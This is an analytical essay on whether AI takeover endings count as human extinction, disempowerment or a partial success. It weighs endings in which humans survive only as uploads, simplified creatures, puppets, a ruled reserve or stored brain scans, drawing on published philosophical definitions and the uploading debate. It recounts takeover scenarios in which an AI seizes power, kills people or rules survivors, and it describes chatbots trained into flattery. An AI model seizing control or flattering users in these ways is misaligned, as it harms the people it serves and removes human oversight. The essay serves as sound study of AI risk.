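# Whether replacing humanity with simulated or simplified beings would be a catastrophe

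## The outcome in question and the cases used to judge it

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly discuss two outcomes. Either people keep control of the technology, or an AI far more capable than any human takes power and everybody dies. Some of these writers also describe outcomes in which an AI takes power and the people alive today lose their bodies or their lives, but something human-like continues to exist because the AI cares slightly about it. Computers might run copies of our brains, new creatures that look and talk like us might occupy some corner of the solar system, or a small population of living humans might remain in an enclosure.

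Two people can agree on every physical detail of such an outcome and still disagree about what to call it. One may call it human extinction, while the other says that humanity survived but lost its power, or even that the outcome was a poor sort of success, since somebody is still there to enjoy something. This affects forecasts, because anyone who estimates the probability of "extinction from AI" has already decided, perhaps without noticing, whether copies and imitations count as part of humanity.

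### How an AI could care about something close to us

The scenario starts from the way developers make present AI systems. They train a large program on human writing and then repeatedly adjust it towards whatever behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this process instils stand-ins for the intended aim. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's companion website, explains the point with squirrels. A squirrel hoards nuts without any idea of winter, because natural selection could produce the urge to hoard long before it could produce a brain that plans for a food shortage. Similarly, sweetness went along with nutrition for our ancestors, so selection tied pleasure to sugar,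 and now that people can manufacture food, the tastiest things are bad for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in recent chatbots. Training often rewarded flattery, and the chatbots now seem to have something like an urge to flatter, even when the user is at risk of psychosis. The training data do not distinguish helping a person from getting them to say the AI helped. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might have learned to prefer approving looks or bright colours, and either preference would lead it to paint the barn red.

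Suppose a system with such drives became able to reshape the world. Its many preferences might include residual care, a weak concern for humans kept from its training. "Care" here means only that, other things being equal, the AI picks outcomes that contain more of whatever the concern has fixed on, whether or not it feels any warmth or other emotion. The evidence for this step is thin. Flattery has been observed in current systems, but the squirrel is an analogy, and it is conjecture that such drives would survive in a far more capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt that even a wish for free people to get what they want would last once an AI began to examine and modify itself.

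### Why the cheapest answer may not be us

An AI's concern for something human-like does not determine how the AI would satisfy it. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the deliberately neutral example of an AI that likes symmetry. Although humans have symmetrical bodies and make many car wheels, the AI could rearrange the same atoms into objects more symmetrical than any human. Even if its notion of symmetry were odd enough to favour the human form, the people alive today would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI would do better to clone the best specimen or engineer an improved one. It would also keep the clones in farms, which would hold more of them than letting them wander about. People have done much the same to chickens. Farmers who wanted eggs bred hens that lay faster and housed them as cheaply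 as they could. Any pressure for kinder treatment comes from people who care about the hens.

"A little care for humans" could lead to very different outcomes, depending on what exactly an AI cares about. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, made the distinction with cows in the discussion under Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Someone who merely likes the look of cows would prefer highly optimised cow-shaped objects to cows. Christiano argued that people also care, a little, about actual cows getting what they want. Another commenter replied that if an AI did extend consideration to something human-like, it would probably judge by some exaggerated human ideal. Whether slight care of either sort would do us any good is a separate dispute about who ends up in control. An AI concerned with the particular people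 alive now might keep them, or copies of them, or only the information in their brains. One concerned with the species could be satisfied by a small breeding population. One that wants human-like minds around can make new ones, and one that wants only approval or human-like behaviour may not need minds.

The delay and resources each option would involve also matter. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guessed at these for an AI pursuing fast industrial growth. Keeping living humans alive would probably delay the growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would take more, though still probably under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning working software copies of their particular brains, might take nearer a trillionth. An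 AI with very little motivation to preserve people might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep only the uploads. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that the extra resources an AI could gain by killing humans fall in the same range, a billionth to a trillionth.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the exact figures shouldn't be relied on. If they are even roughly right, uploads need about a thousandth of the resources of the most generous option, which is a reason to choose uploads. But the most generous option needs only a billionth of the total resources, so an AI that cared even slightly more for living people than for uploads could easily provide for living people. The difference in resources would therefore lead an AI to replace us only if it cared no more, or barely more, for us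 than for the replacements.

### The endings that Yudkowsky and Soares describe

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, has the longest list of such endings. In one, the AI decides it cannot spare much matter for humans, so it digitises all our brains, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first digital humans to master that environment become permanent dictators of "some lonely clump of computers floating in space". In another, the AI preserves an edited version of humanity that it finds more palatable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how conservation-minded people, given enough power, might edit child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites out of nature.

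In other endings on the list, humans survive under odd conditions. In one, the AI builds a small habitable world and grants people's every apparent preference, including spiteful and vengeful ones. In another, it governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they chafe against those values. In a third, it lets humanity grow and change but steers that growth towards its own tastes.

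In some of these cases, humanity survives only as information. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued its own history might preserve our brains in amber or store a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged. In what they call the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI, its probes meet distant aliens, who buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. The humans in the alien zoo could then debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died".

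The bleakest case is a parable that Soares wrote in 2023 and reprinted on the *Why don't you care about the values of any entities* page of If Anyone Builds It. An AI burns every human for fuel and uses the resources of many galaxies to stage puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives left over from training. Nobody is watching, and the AI, which never had feelings, long ago had its own machinery taken apart. No two of the puppets' utterances are alike, a detail Soares added to answer people who take comfort in the thought that an AI's values would be complex. On the same page, he and Yudkowsky write that they care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors, so they object to the puppets' lack of inner life, not to their being non-biological.

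They do not forecast any of this, and they write that the endings involving slight care "aren't predictions." They mostly expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone and keep nothing. If it did turn out to care slightly, they think the result would be much weirder than their examples.

Other writers describe similar outcomes. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". Later, engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like rooms, watch readouts all day and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of an earlier AI's drives. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected that if any concern for humans survived a takeover, the usual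 result would be something like low-fidelity simulated humans who praise the AI around the clock. The resemblance is weak evidence that such things would happen, because these writers belong to one small community and share many assumptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they are not particularly attached to their story.

### Simulations, uploads and simulated people

In this discussion, a simulation is an environment that a computer calculates, such as a landscape with weather and a town. It may have nobody in it, and a living human can visit it through a headset.

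A video-game character is something a program draws. For a simple character, the computer stores a few facts, such as its position and lines of dialogue, along with rules for what it does when a player comes near. When a shopkeeper grumbles about the price of bread, no process in the machine amounts to remembering the bread or worrying about it. Better software can give the shopkeeper new lines for every visitor, and the performance can become very convincing without anyone having built a mind for the character.

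A simulated person is a mind that runs as software. Like a human brain, the program takes in its surroundings, lays down memories, forms wishes and acts on them, and this activity produces its speech. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated person would have experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. But it at least has the inner workings of a mind, which the shopkeeper lacks.

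An upload is a simulated person whose starting state comes from a scan of one individual's brain, so it begins with that individual's memories, habits and attachments. A computer could also run a simulated person who never had a body and whose childhood memories, if any, did not come from a real person. When counting deaths, Greenblatt of Redwood Research treats uploads as survivors if the people uploaded would accept the change on reflection, and leaves out simulated humans who do not derive from anyone now living. A stored brain scan is not an upload unless a computer runs it. An imitation built from a dead man's letters and recordings is not an upload either, because it copies what he said and wrote, not his brain.

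### Six test cases and two comparisons

The published scenarios are hard to judge because they combine several features, which the eight cases below separate. The first six cases are the outcomes in dispute, and the last two mark the ends of the scale. The question about experiences covers only humans and human-like beings, not the AI itself.

| Case | What happens | Do living humans remain? | Do people alive today continue? | Does anyone have experiences? | Who is in control? |
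|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | The AI scans everyone alive, destroys their bodies and runs the scans in a rich simulation | No | Yes, if an upload is still the same person | Yes, if software minds can | The AI |
| Newly made | Everyone alive dies, and the AI creates new simulated people with full human minds | No | No | Yes, if software minds can | The AI |
| Simplified | Everyone alive dies, and contented human-like minds with reduced abilities take their place | No | No | Probably, within a narrower range | The AI |
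| Puppets | Everyone alive dies, and figures that act like humans but experience nothing take their place | No | No | No | The AI |
| Reserve | The AI keeps a small living human population, perhaps alters it, and rules it | Yes, a few | A few at most, perhaps altered | Yes | The AI |
| Records | Everyone alive dies, and the AI stores their brain scans but never runs them | No | Only as stored data | No | The AI |
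| Nothing left (comparison) | Everyone dies and nothing human-like follows | No | No | No | The AI, if it lasts |
| Chosen uploading (comparison) | People who control their own future freely move into simulations | Only those who decline to move | Yes, if an upload is still the same person | Yes, if software minds can | The people themselves |

Some details of the cases are stipulations. In Scanned the AI stays in charge, whereas in the ending that Yudkowsky and Soares describe it walks away and human dictators take over. In Records nobody ever runs the files. If aliens bought and ran them, the case would become close to Scanned, after a very long gap. Simplified covers both biological and software minds, whereas the corgi-like creatures of AI 2027 have biological bodies. In Puppets the figures have no experience, although a visitor who met them might have no way to discover this.

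These cases can be judged as extinction, disempowerment or partial success, and authors define each term differently. Extinction means that humanity has come to an end. Disempowerment means that humanity still exists but has permanently lost any real say over its future. Partial success means that the outcome is far worse than the best possible one but preserves something of real value.

The last four columns of the table are the questions discussed next, because the verdict depends on their answers. If beings with experiences remain, it also depends on how good their lives are and what a life without a body or a real world would lack. Some pairs of cases differ in essentially one column, so comparing them helps show how much that column matters. Scanned and Newly made differ in whether the people alive today continue, and Scanned and Chosen uploading differ in who decides. Puppets and Nothing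 left have nearly the same entries, so anyone who thinks the puppets are better than an empty universe must value something outside the table, perhaps the human shape itself.

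## Choosing a definition of extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

### The last living human

The simplest definition of human extinction is the biological one, that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this definition in its analysis of how AI could destroy people or permanently sideline them. Under it, a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. If the survivors could not have children, humanity would become extinct only when the last of them died.

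Most of the test cases are easy to sort by this rule. Nothing left, Scanned, Newly made, Puppets and Records are all biological extinction, because a program or a data file is not a living member of any species. Reserve is not extinction, however few people the AI keeps. Simplified is less clear because it depends on what the replacements are. If they are software, the species is extinct. If they are living creatures that the AI engineered from humans, the answer depends on whether biologists would class them as Homo sapiens. AI 2027's comparison of such creatures to corgis doesn't settle this, since zoologists still disagree about whether dogs and wolves are separate species.

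If every living person freely chose to be uploaded, the outcome would be biological extinction, just as if everyone had burned to death. One can accept this awkward result by treating "extinction" as a factual word like "death" and asking separately whether a particular extinction was bad. But then a forecast of extinction would no longer, by itself, be a forecast of disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki class biological extinction as an existential catastrophe, the usual term for the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. They explicitly assume that the end of the species would also end humanity's prospects. They add that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to define continuity and revise the classification. People who argue about Scanned and Newly made are arguing about that assumption, so the biological definition can't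 settle those cases for them.

### Alive but without power

Humanity can also be permanently disempowered without going extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, with no realistic way of regaining it. This could happen even if people were numerous, healthy and rich. Handing decisions to machines doesn't meet the definition while people can still take the decisions back, and neither does a long but temporary loss of control. Anyone who claims that a loss of control is permanent has to explain why nobody could reverse it.

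Reserve is the clearest example because the AI's rule there is defined as permanent. It may also meet their definition of irreversible civilisational collapse, in which survivors permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. They allow these endpoints to overlap, so Reserve could fall under both.

The Scanned case is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether uploads count as humanity, even though the physical facts are the same. If only living members of the species count, humanity is extinct and nobody is left to disempower. If uploads also count, humanity has survived but its entire population has lost its power.

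In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne draw the boundary elsewhere. They want to estimate the chance that humanity survives AI over a few thousand years, and they count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as not surviving. Extinction is the complete elimination of human life. Near-extinction means the population is drastically smaller for thousands of years. Loss of autonomy means AI systems are so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. The three philosophers leave out what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may still allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

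Reserve is therefore a failure to survive, even if the people in it are free and happy, because there are so few of them. For Scanned, suppose that uploads count as human life and that people in the simulation marry, quarrel and change jobs as they please, while the AI permanently decides everything about the world outside. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, this is permanent disempowerment, an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues could call it survival with a loss of control, but their terms don't commit them to that, because they never say whether a software person counts as human life. They add that readers may substitute their own terms without affecting the arguments, though a stricter notion of doom will have a lower probability.

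### Extinction with and without successors

Many writers on existential risk use "human extinction" to mean something other than the loss of the species. Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, separates three senses of the term. Terminal extinction, or biological extinction, is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Final extinction also requires that we leave no successors. Normative extinction occurs when we leave successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness or a certain moral status (mattering morally for one's own sake).

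Torres applies these definitions to an AI that kills everyone in order to make paperclips. This would be normative extinction, because the AI does nothing but make paperclips and lacks whatever would give the rest of history some value. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including this AI, so it would not be final extinction.

Oddly, this means that final extinction does not occur in Scanned, Newly made, Simplified, Puppets or Records, since the AI survives in each. It occurs in Nothing left only if the AI also perishes. The condition "no successors" therefore makes very little difference when the killer is itself a successor, and how we classify these cases depends almost entirely on which qualities successors ought to have. For Puppets the answer is fairly plain if consciousness is on the list. For Simplified it depends on which abilities are on the list, and for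 Scanned and Newly made on whether software can have experiences. An AI without experiences might also rule a simulation full of people who have them, and it is unclear whether the AI or the people would be the successors that matter.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI". As a warning to readers, Torres argues that many notable signatories belong to a worldview on which the end of *Homo sapiens* would be no great loss if the right sort of successors followed. The evidence is quotations from writers in that tradition, not a survey of signatories, and Torres accepts that not all signatories hold the view. The statement does not define extinction, so readers could not tell from it how its signatories would classify Newly made.

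The best-known definition in that tradition is from Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2013 that an existential risk is one that could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end or permanently destroy most of its "potential for desirable future development". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, thinks this definition is probably the most cited. Bostrom chose "Earth-originating intelligent life" over "*Homo sapiens*" because he saw no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value.

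Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, had already found a counterexample to the species-based definition and another to an earlier version of this wording. In the first, our descendants evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, so *Homo sapiens* is extinct but nothing has gone wrong. In the second, engineers upload a religious extremist, who makes many copies of himself. The copies improve themselves until they far surpass us, destroy humanity, and go on to settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled a good deal of potential, so Bostrom's wording does not count this as an existential catastrophe, even though he himself treats such an outcome as one.

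Whether the extremist example works depends on how one reads "desirable", a word in Bostrom's 2013 version. A galaxy of contented fanatics may have wealth and happiness without being a desirable development, and Bostrom could say so. But as Torres points out, no neutral fact then settles what our potential is. A believer in technological progress and someone who wants humanity to return to hunting and gathering would assess the same future differently. The second person might find little to regret in Reserve, if the AI kept its humans in a forest and otherwise left them alone. Torres's tentative fix was to define the group at risk as our present population or any future one that we care about. This handles both examples, but it makes the answer depend on who "we" are.

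In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that Ord asks readers to count as part of humanity any "new kinds of moral agents" to which we might give rise. He does so because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he fears the loss of that capacity.

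Greaves treats Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent, but they differ here if Ord's clause is read strictly. An AI that could recite every moral argument without acting on any of them would be Earth-originating and intelligent, but presumably neither it nor the puppets would be moral agents in Ord's sense. Simulated people with full human minds would be moral agents, if minds like ours can run as software. The creatures in Simplified might not be, if they could no longer ask whether something is right. Newly made would still be unacceptable on Ord's terms, because humanity would exist in his extended sense but the AI's rule would have destroyed its potential.

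Greaves also rejects "the extinction of the human species" as a definition of existential catastrophe. One reason is that humanity must end some time, because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable. Another is that, from an impartial point of view, replacing humans need not be a catastrophe if the replacement shares what makes humans special. The features she names are intelligence and sentience, the capacity for experiences that go well or badly. Her improved version refers to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, *sentient* life. Under this definition, the extinction would still have happened if an AI with no experiences, or any number of puppets, outlived us. She adds that the existence of unrelated aliens doesn't affect whether Earth's own life has ended.

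### Measuring a catastrophe by what it costs

Even in that form, Greaves thinks extinction is too narrow a notion, since a permanent worldwide tyranny could be about as bad. She therefore looks for a definition in terms of loss. One option is to judge by the actual outcome, so that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe if it caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But nobody could be certain at the time, because a tyranny that looked permanent might fall a century later. Helping someone across the road could also count as an existential catastrophe, because it slightly changes the timing of events, and so which people come into existence, and might lead by a long and unpredictable chain to a dictator. Greaves thinks this is odd but not a decisive objection. Still, it gives some reason to judge by the expected value beforehand, which is the average value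 of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each is on the evidence.

In symbols, her version is:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{extinct}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{before}}$ is the expected value of the future as things stand, $V_{\text{after}}$ is its expected value if the event happens, and $V_{\text{extinct}}$ is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if the loss is above some threshold. Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague. She also prefers to require that the loss be permanent. Because the formula measures the loss relative to extinction, it picks out very bad events only if early extinction is very bad, which some philosophers deny.

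If we count the world after extinction as worth nothing, the denominator is just $V_{\text{before}}$, and the loss is the fraction of expected value that disappears. The full denominator subtracts the value that would remain after extinction, because the world might contain value that doesn't depend on us. Suppose that unreachable aliens enjoy 900 units of value whatever we do, and that humanity's future adds an expected 100. Our extinction would reduce the total from 1,000 to 900, a fall of only 10%, which is below both thresholds. Dividing the fall by the 100 units that depended on us gives a loss of 100%.

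The threshold determines whether an intermediate outcome counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 after extinction, and someone judges the life of the uploads in Scanned to be worth 30. The loss is 70%, which is a catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. Since 30% of the value remains, the same person could call Scanned both a catastrophe and a partial success without contradiction.

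Whether 30 is a sensible figure depends on how value grows with resources. Greenblatt guessed that uploads would need around a trillionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, because more matter and energy can support more good lives, then simulating everyone now alive loses close to 100% of the possible value, however pleasant the simulation is. Someone who thinks that eight billion people living well for a very long time is already most of what anyone could reasonably want would put the loss much lower. Much of the disagreement over whether Scanned is a disaster or a consolation probably comes from this difference rather than from views about uploads.

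The formula has a harsher consequence for Newly made. Greaves says in a note that takeover by an AI with no experiences, together with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. Killing everyone alive might therefore not count as one if the AI then filled the galaxy with happy new people, because the sum would include eight billion deaths but trillions of good lives. Readers who find this intolerable have a reason to use separate terms for the killing and the lost future.

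Calculating $V_{\text{after}}$ takes care because an event can be evidence of a catastrophe without being one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this and everyone else still has hope. When the public finds out years later, expectations collapse, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. The same would be true if uploads slowly realised that their AI would never hand over control. Greaves therefore asks what would follow if the event took place, not what we would conclude on learning that it had.

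Bostrom and Ord write about lost "potential" rather than expected value. Greaves argues that if potential means the best future that remains possible, hardly anything destroys it. A tyranny with a 1% chance of being overthrown, for example, would be a catastrophe even though the best possible future could still happen. Records is a purer example. Nobody ever runs the brain scans, but somebody could until the disk decays. Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, but that would leave out many scenarios that worry people precisely because they don't expect humanity to act well. Greaves concludes that the only good way to understand potential makes it the same as expected value, so she prefers to refer to expected value directly.

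### What "humanity" has to include

Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, traces these disagreements to the word "humanity". She argues that writers include in its meaning whatever they value about humans, and so disagree about when humanity has ended. To show this, she starts from the dictionary sense, all living human beings taken together, and describes futures in which humans survive but humanity seems to have ended.

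In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but never rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, every human lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. The species survives in all three scenarios, yet she doubts that anyone who works to prevent extinction would be satisfied to learn that a few happy people had survived. Anyone who would say that humanity has ended in these futures must mean more by "humanity" than the species.

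If humanity consists in the ability to reason, make discoveries, create and flourish together, then uploads or conscious machines might do all of it, perhaps better, with no disease and less work. Humanity could therefore outlive the last human being. She notes that Bostrom openly accepts this and that Ord seems to. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that the resources we use can support artificial beings with better lives.

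Finneron-Burns, unlike them, defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends in Scanned, Newly made, Simplified and Puppets. It probably also ends in Reserve, because a very small population is unlikely to flourish or to carry on scientific and cultural progress. In Chosen uploading, it ends if everybody uploads. In her view, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Her case for including bodies rests on the kinship we feel with other humans, which not everybody will find sufficient.

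Finneron-Burns's diagnosis is more convincing than her definition. She says the definition reflects what many people value, but she supports this with intuitions about cases, not with evidence of what people think. Making flourishing part of the meaning also implies, strangely, that if a world tyranny made everyone wretched for a century and then fell, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived but suffered. She recognises this alternative when, discussing the philosopher Johann Frick, she asks whether flourishing is part of what humanity *is* or only what gives humanity its value. In Simplified, the answer determines whether we say that humanity has ended or that it goes on in a form hardly worth having, but little of practical importance seems to depend on this. Whether uploads count as part of humanity matters much more, because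 chosen uploading might be one of the best futures open to us or might be the end of us.

### A dispute over digital minds

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a debate week. Users voted on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. In a footnote to *Announcing*, the post that set out the rules, the organiser explained that "our" meant Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the value we can hope for probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish.

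One commenter on that post described AIs that take over but keep most humans alive, partly out of a small amount of kindness, and couldn't tell how the definition applied to this case. The organiser was unsure whether to count AI takeover as extinction or just as a worse future. Under a later edit, it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems were living good lives after having killed all humans at some point in the past. The organiser decided to treat this as a feature of the definition.

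In Toby Tremlett's voting thread, *Discussion Thread* (2025), William Kiely complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the question. Under the footnote, he argued, an AI could take over and kill every biological human this century, and this would not count as extinction so long as the AI kept existing. He ignored the footnote and voted on the ordinary meaning. Tremlett suggested that worlds with morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, but worlds in which humans died out and an AI without consciousness or moral value took over would count as extinction.

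Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written on these definitions with Ord, disliked building a judgement about moral value into the question. He said this might work for people who believe in moral facts, but people who don't could disagree forever about what counts as extinction. He also asked whether a case that Tremlett would call extinction would still count if some component of the AI had a small amount of moral value. He preferred to group securing any future at all with keeping the future in human hands, and to treat improving the futures that humans or AIs control as a separate option.

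Cotton-Barratt is right about Tremlett's wording, but Greaves's definition offers a partial way out. Whether a being is sentient is a question of fact, though a very hard one, so two people who disagree about morality could still agree on whether sentient life had ended. The definition still depends on a moral judgement, because Greaves picked sentience on the grounds that it matters, but people can argue about that choice openly, once, before they start classifying scenarios. Greaves herself doubts that purely factual definitions gain much, because people with different values will then agree on which events are catastrophes but disagree about how bad a catastrophe is. The AI with one valuable component is a harder problem. Any yes-or-no term needs a cut-off, which is a point in favour of measuring how much has been lost.

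### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that software minds have experiences, that the AI's rule is permanent, and that the AI spends only a tiny fraction of its resources on whatever it keeps. The entries for normative extinction are based on the replacements where there are any, and otherwise on the AI. Under these assumptions, Bostrom's and Ord's definitions would give the same answers as Greaves's.

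| Case | Biological extinction: Sienicki and Sienicki | Permanent disempowerment: Sienicki and Sienicki | Not surviving: Cappelen and colleagues | Final extinction: Torres | Normative extinction: Torres | Existential catastrophe: Greaves | End of humanity: Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | Yes | Yes, if uploads count as humanity | Yes, unless uploads count as human life and run their own lives | No | No | Yes | Yes |
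| Newly made | Yes | Yes, if the new people count as humanity | Yes, unless they count as human life and run their own lives | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified | Yes, unless they still belong to *Homo sapiens* | Yes, if they count as humanity | Probably | No | Depends which abilities matter | Yes | Yes |
| Puppets | Yes | Nobody left to disempower | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably |
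| Records | Yes | Nobody left to disempower | Yes | No | Yes, if the AI lacks what matters | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing left | Yes | Nobody left to disempower | Yes | Only if the AI perishes too | Yes, if the AI lasts and lacks what matters | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen uploading | Only if nobody declines | No | No, if uploads count as human life | No | No | No | Yes, if nobody declines |

Nothing left is easy to classify, apart from the technicality about a surviving AI, and Puppets and Records are almost as easy. The definitions disagree most about Reserve and Chosen uploading, and in opposite directions. Reserve has living human bodies but very little else that people hope for from the future, so it is not biological extinction but meets most of the other definitions of disaster. Chosen uploading may have everything except the bodies. Someone who used biological extinction as the only measure of disaster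 would have to prefer a few captives in an enclosure to a free civilisation of uploads, which is a good reason not to use it alone.

Scanned counts as disempowerment if an upload is a human being and as extinction if it isn't. This affects the label more than the size of the loss, which is nearly total on Greaves's measure unless one thinks a small happy population is already most of what matters.

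The Scanned and Newly made rows match in every column. Yet if you were scanned, you might wake up in a simulated town, whereas if its residents were newly made, you would be dead and a stranger would live there. These definitions miss the difference because they concern humanity as a whole. Finneron-Burns observes that humanity, as Ord writes about it, could remain the same thing even if a different person replaced each of us.

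## Whether the people alive now would survive

Most people hearing about an AI takeover would first want to know whether they would survive it. In the test cases, the question is whether some eight billion people have died. In Nothing left, Newly made, Simplified and Puppets they plainly have, because any replacements are either other people or not people at all. In Reserve nearly everyone has died, and some of the few who remain may not have survived either. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt counts it as a death when an AI turns someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of the change.

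That leaves Scanned and Records, in which everyone's body is gone but the information in their brains remains. Whether those people have died depends on what a person is.

### Living bodies and continuing minds

Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism, a human animal. The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli distinguishes two versions of this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. In one, you are essentially a living organism, so you stop existing when you die. In the other, you may go on existing for a while as a corpse. Under either version, the people in Scanned don't survive, because the AI destroys their bodies and a program isn't an organism.

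An animalist needs to explain why you survive the constant replacement of your cells but not the scan. Sauchelli draws on philosophers of biology who say that an organism persists as long as its internal organisation stays sufficiently continuous. Growing new skin doesn't interrupt that organisation, but taking a brain apart to scan it does. For an animalist, eight billion people die in Scanned, and the programs that remember being us are mistaken.

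On the psychological view, each of us is a mind, and we last as long as our memories, plans, character and perhaps consciousness continue in the right way. Its supporters point to cases where the mind and the body don't continue together. Machines might keep a body alive after it has permanently lost the capacity to think or feel, and many would say that the person is gone even though the organism remains. If surgeons could move your brain into another body and your mind went with it, many people think you would wake up in the new body.

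In Scanned, the AI keeps the mind but discards the brain. Psychological theories differ over which mental states count, how many must carry over, and what has to connect the earlier states to the later ones. If a causal chain is enough to connect them, the scan provides one, since your upload remembers your wedding because you were there. But if the same brain has to carry the states, the scan kills you. The transplant case doesn't help us choose between these versions, because the brain moves with the mind.

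A psychological theorist who thinks software can't have experiences will usually agree with the animalist that the people alive now would die, since no conscious mind would continue. Suppose for now that software can have experiences.

### Sudden and gradual uploading

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes how a destructive scan might work. A machine freezes the brain, records its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and loads the result into a computer model that simulates how the neurons behave. He then gives one argument that the person would survive and one that they would not.

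The pessimistic argument starts by supposing that a technician uploaded Dave yesterday without damaging his brain. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has Dave's body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave, with Dave's friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is a copy. A destructive upload differs only in destroying the original brain. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see why killing BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

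One answer is that people survive as whichever later being continues them most closely. That is BioDave, the biological original, if he still exists, and otherwise DigiDave, the upload. Your survival would then depend on whether some other being exists, which Chalmers expects some people to find unacceptable.

In the optimistic argument, an engineer replaces Dave's brain in stages, swapping 1% of it each month for a silicon circuit that does the same job. Let $D_n$ be the person after $n$ months. If each swap leaves the same person, so that $D_{n+1} = D_n$ for every $n$ from 0 to 99, then $D_{100} = D_0$, and Dave has survived with no biological brain left. Anyone who denies this has to say which swap killed him. If the engineer makes the swaps small enough, the sceptic has to claim that replacing a single neuron could kill a person. The sceptic could instead say that survival comes in degrees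 and Dave slowly fades away, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too.

The engineer can then speed the process up. Chalmers imagines replacing Dave's neurons over a few hours while Dave's stream of consciousness continues unbroken. Chalmers considers such continuity an extremely strong reason to say that the same person is still there. If hours are acceptable, minutes seem acceptable too, and then seconds. At the limit, the engineer replaces the whole brain at once, which is the destructive upload again.

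The two arguments can't both be sound. The weakest step in the optimistic one is the move from very fast replacement to instantaneous replacement. Even when gradual replacement is fast, a series of partly biological brains links the old Dave to the new one, and a scan provides no such link. Similarly, a ship whose owner replaces its planks one at a time is arguably still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is not. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimist's best reply, though he doubts that what is true of ships is also true of people.

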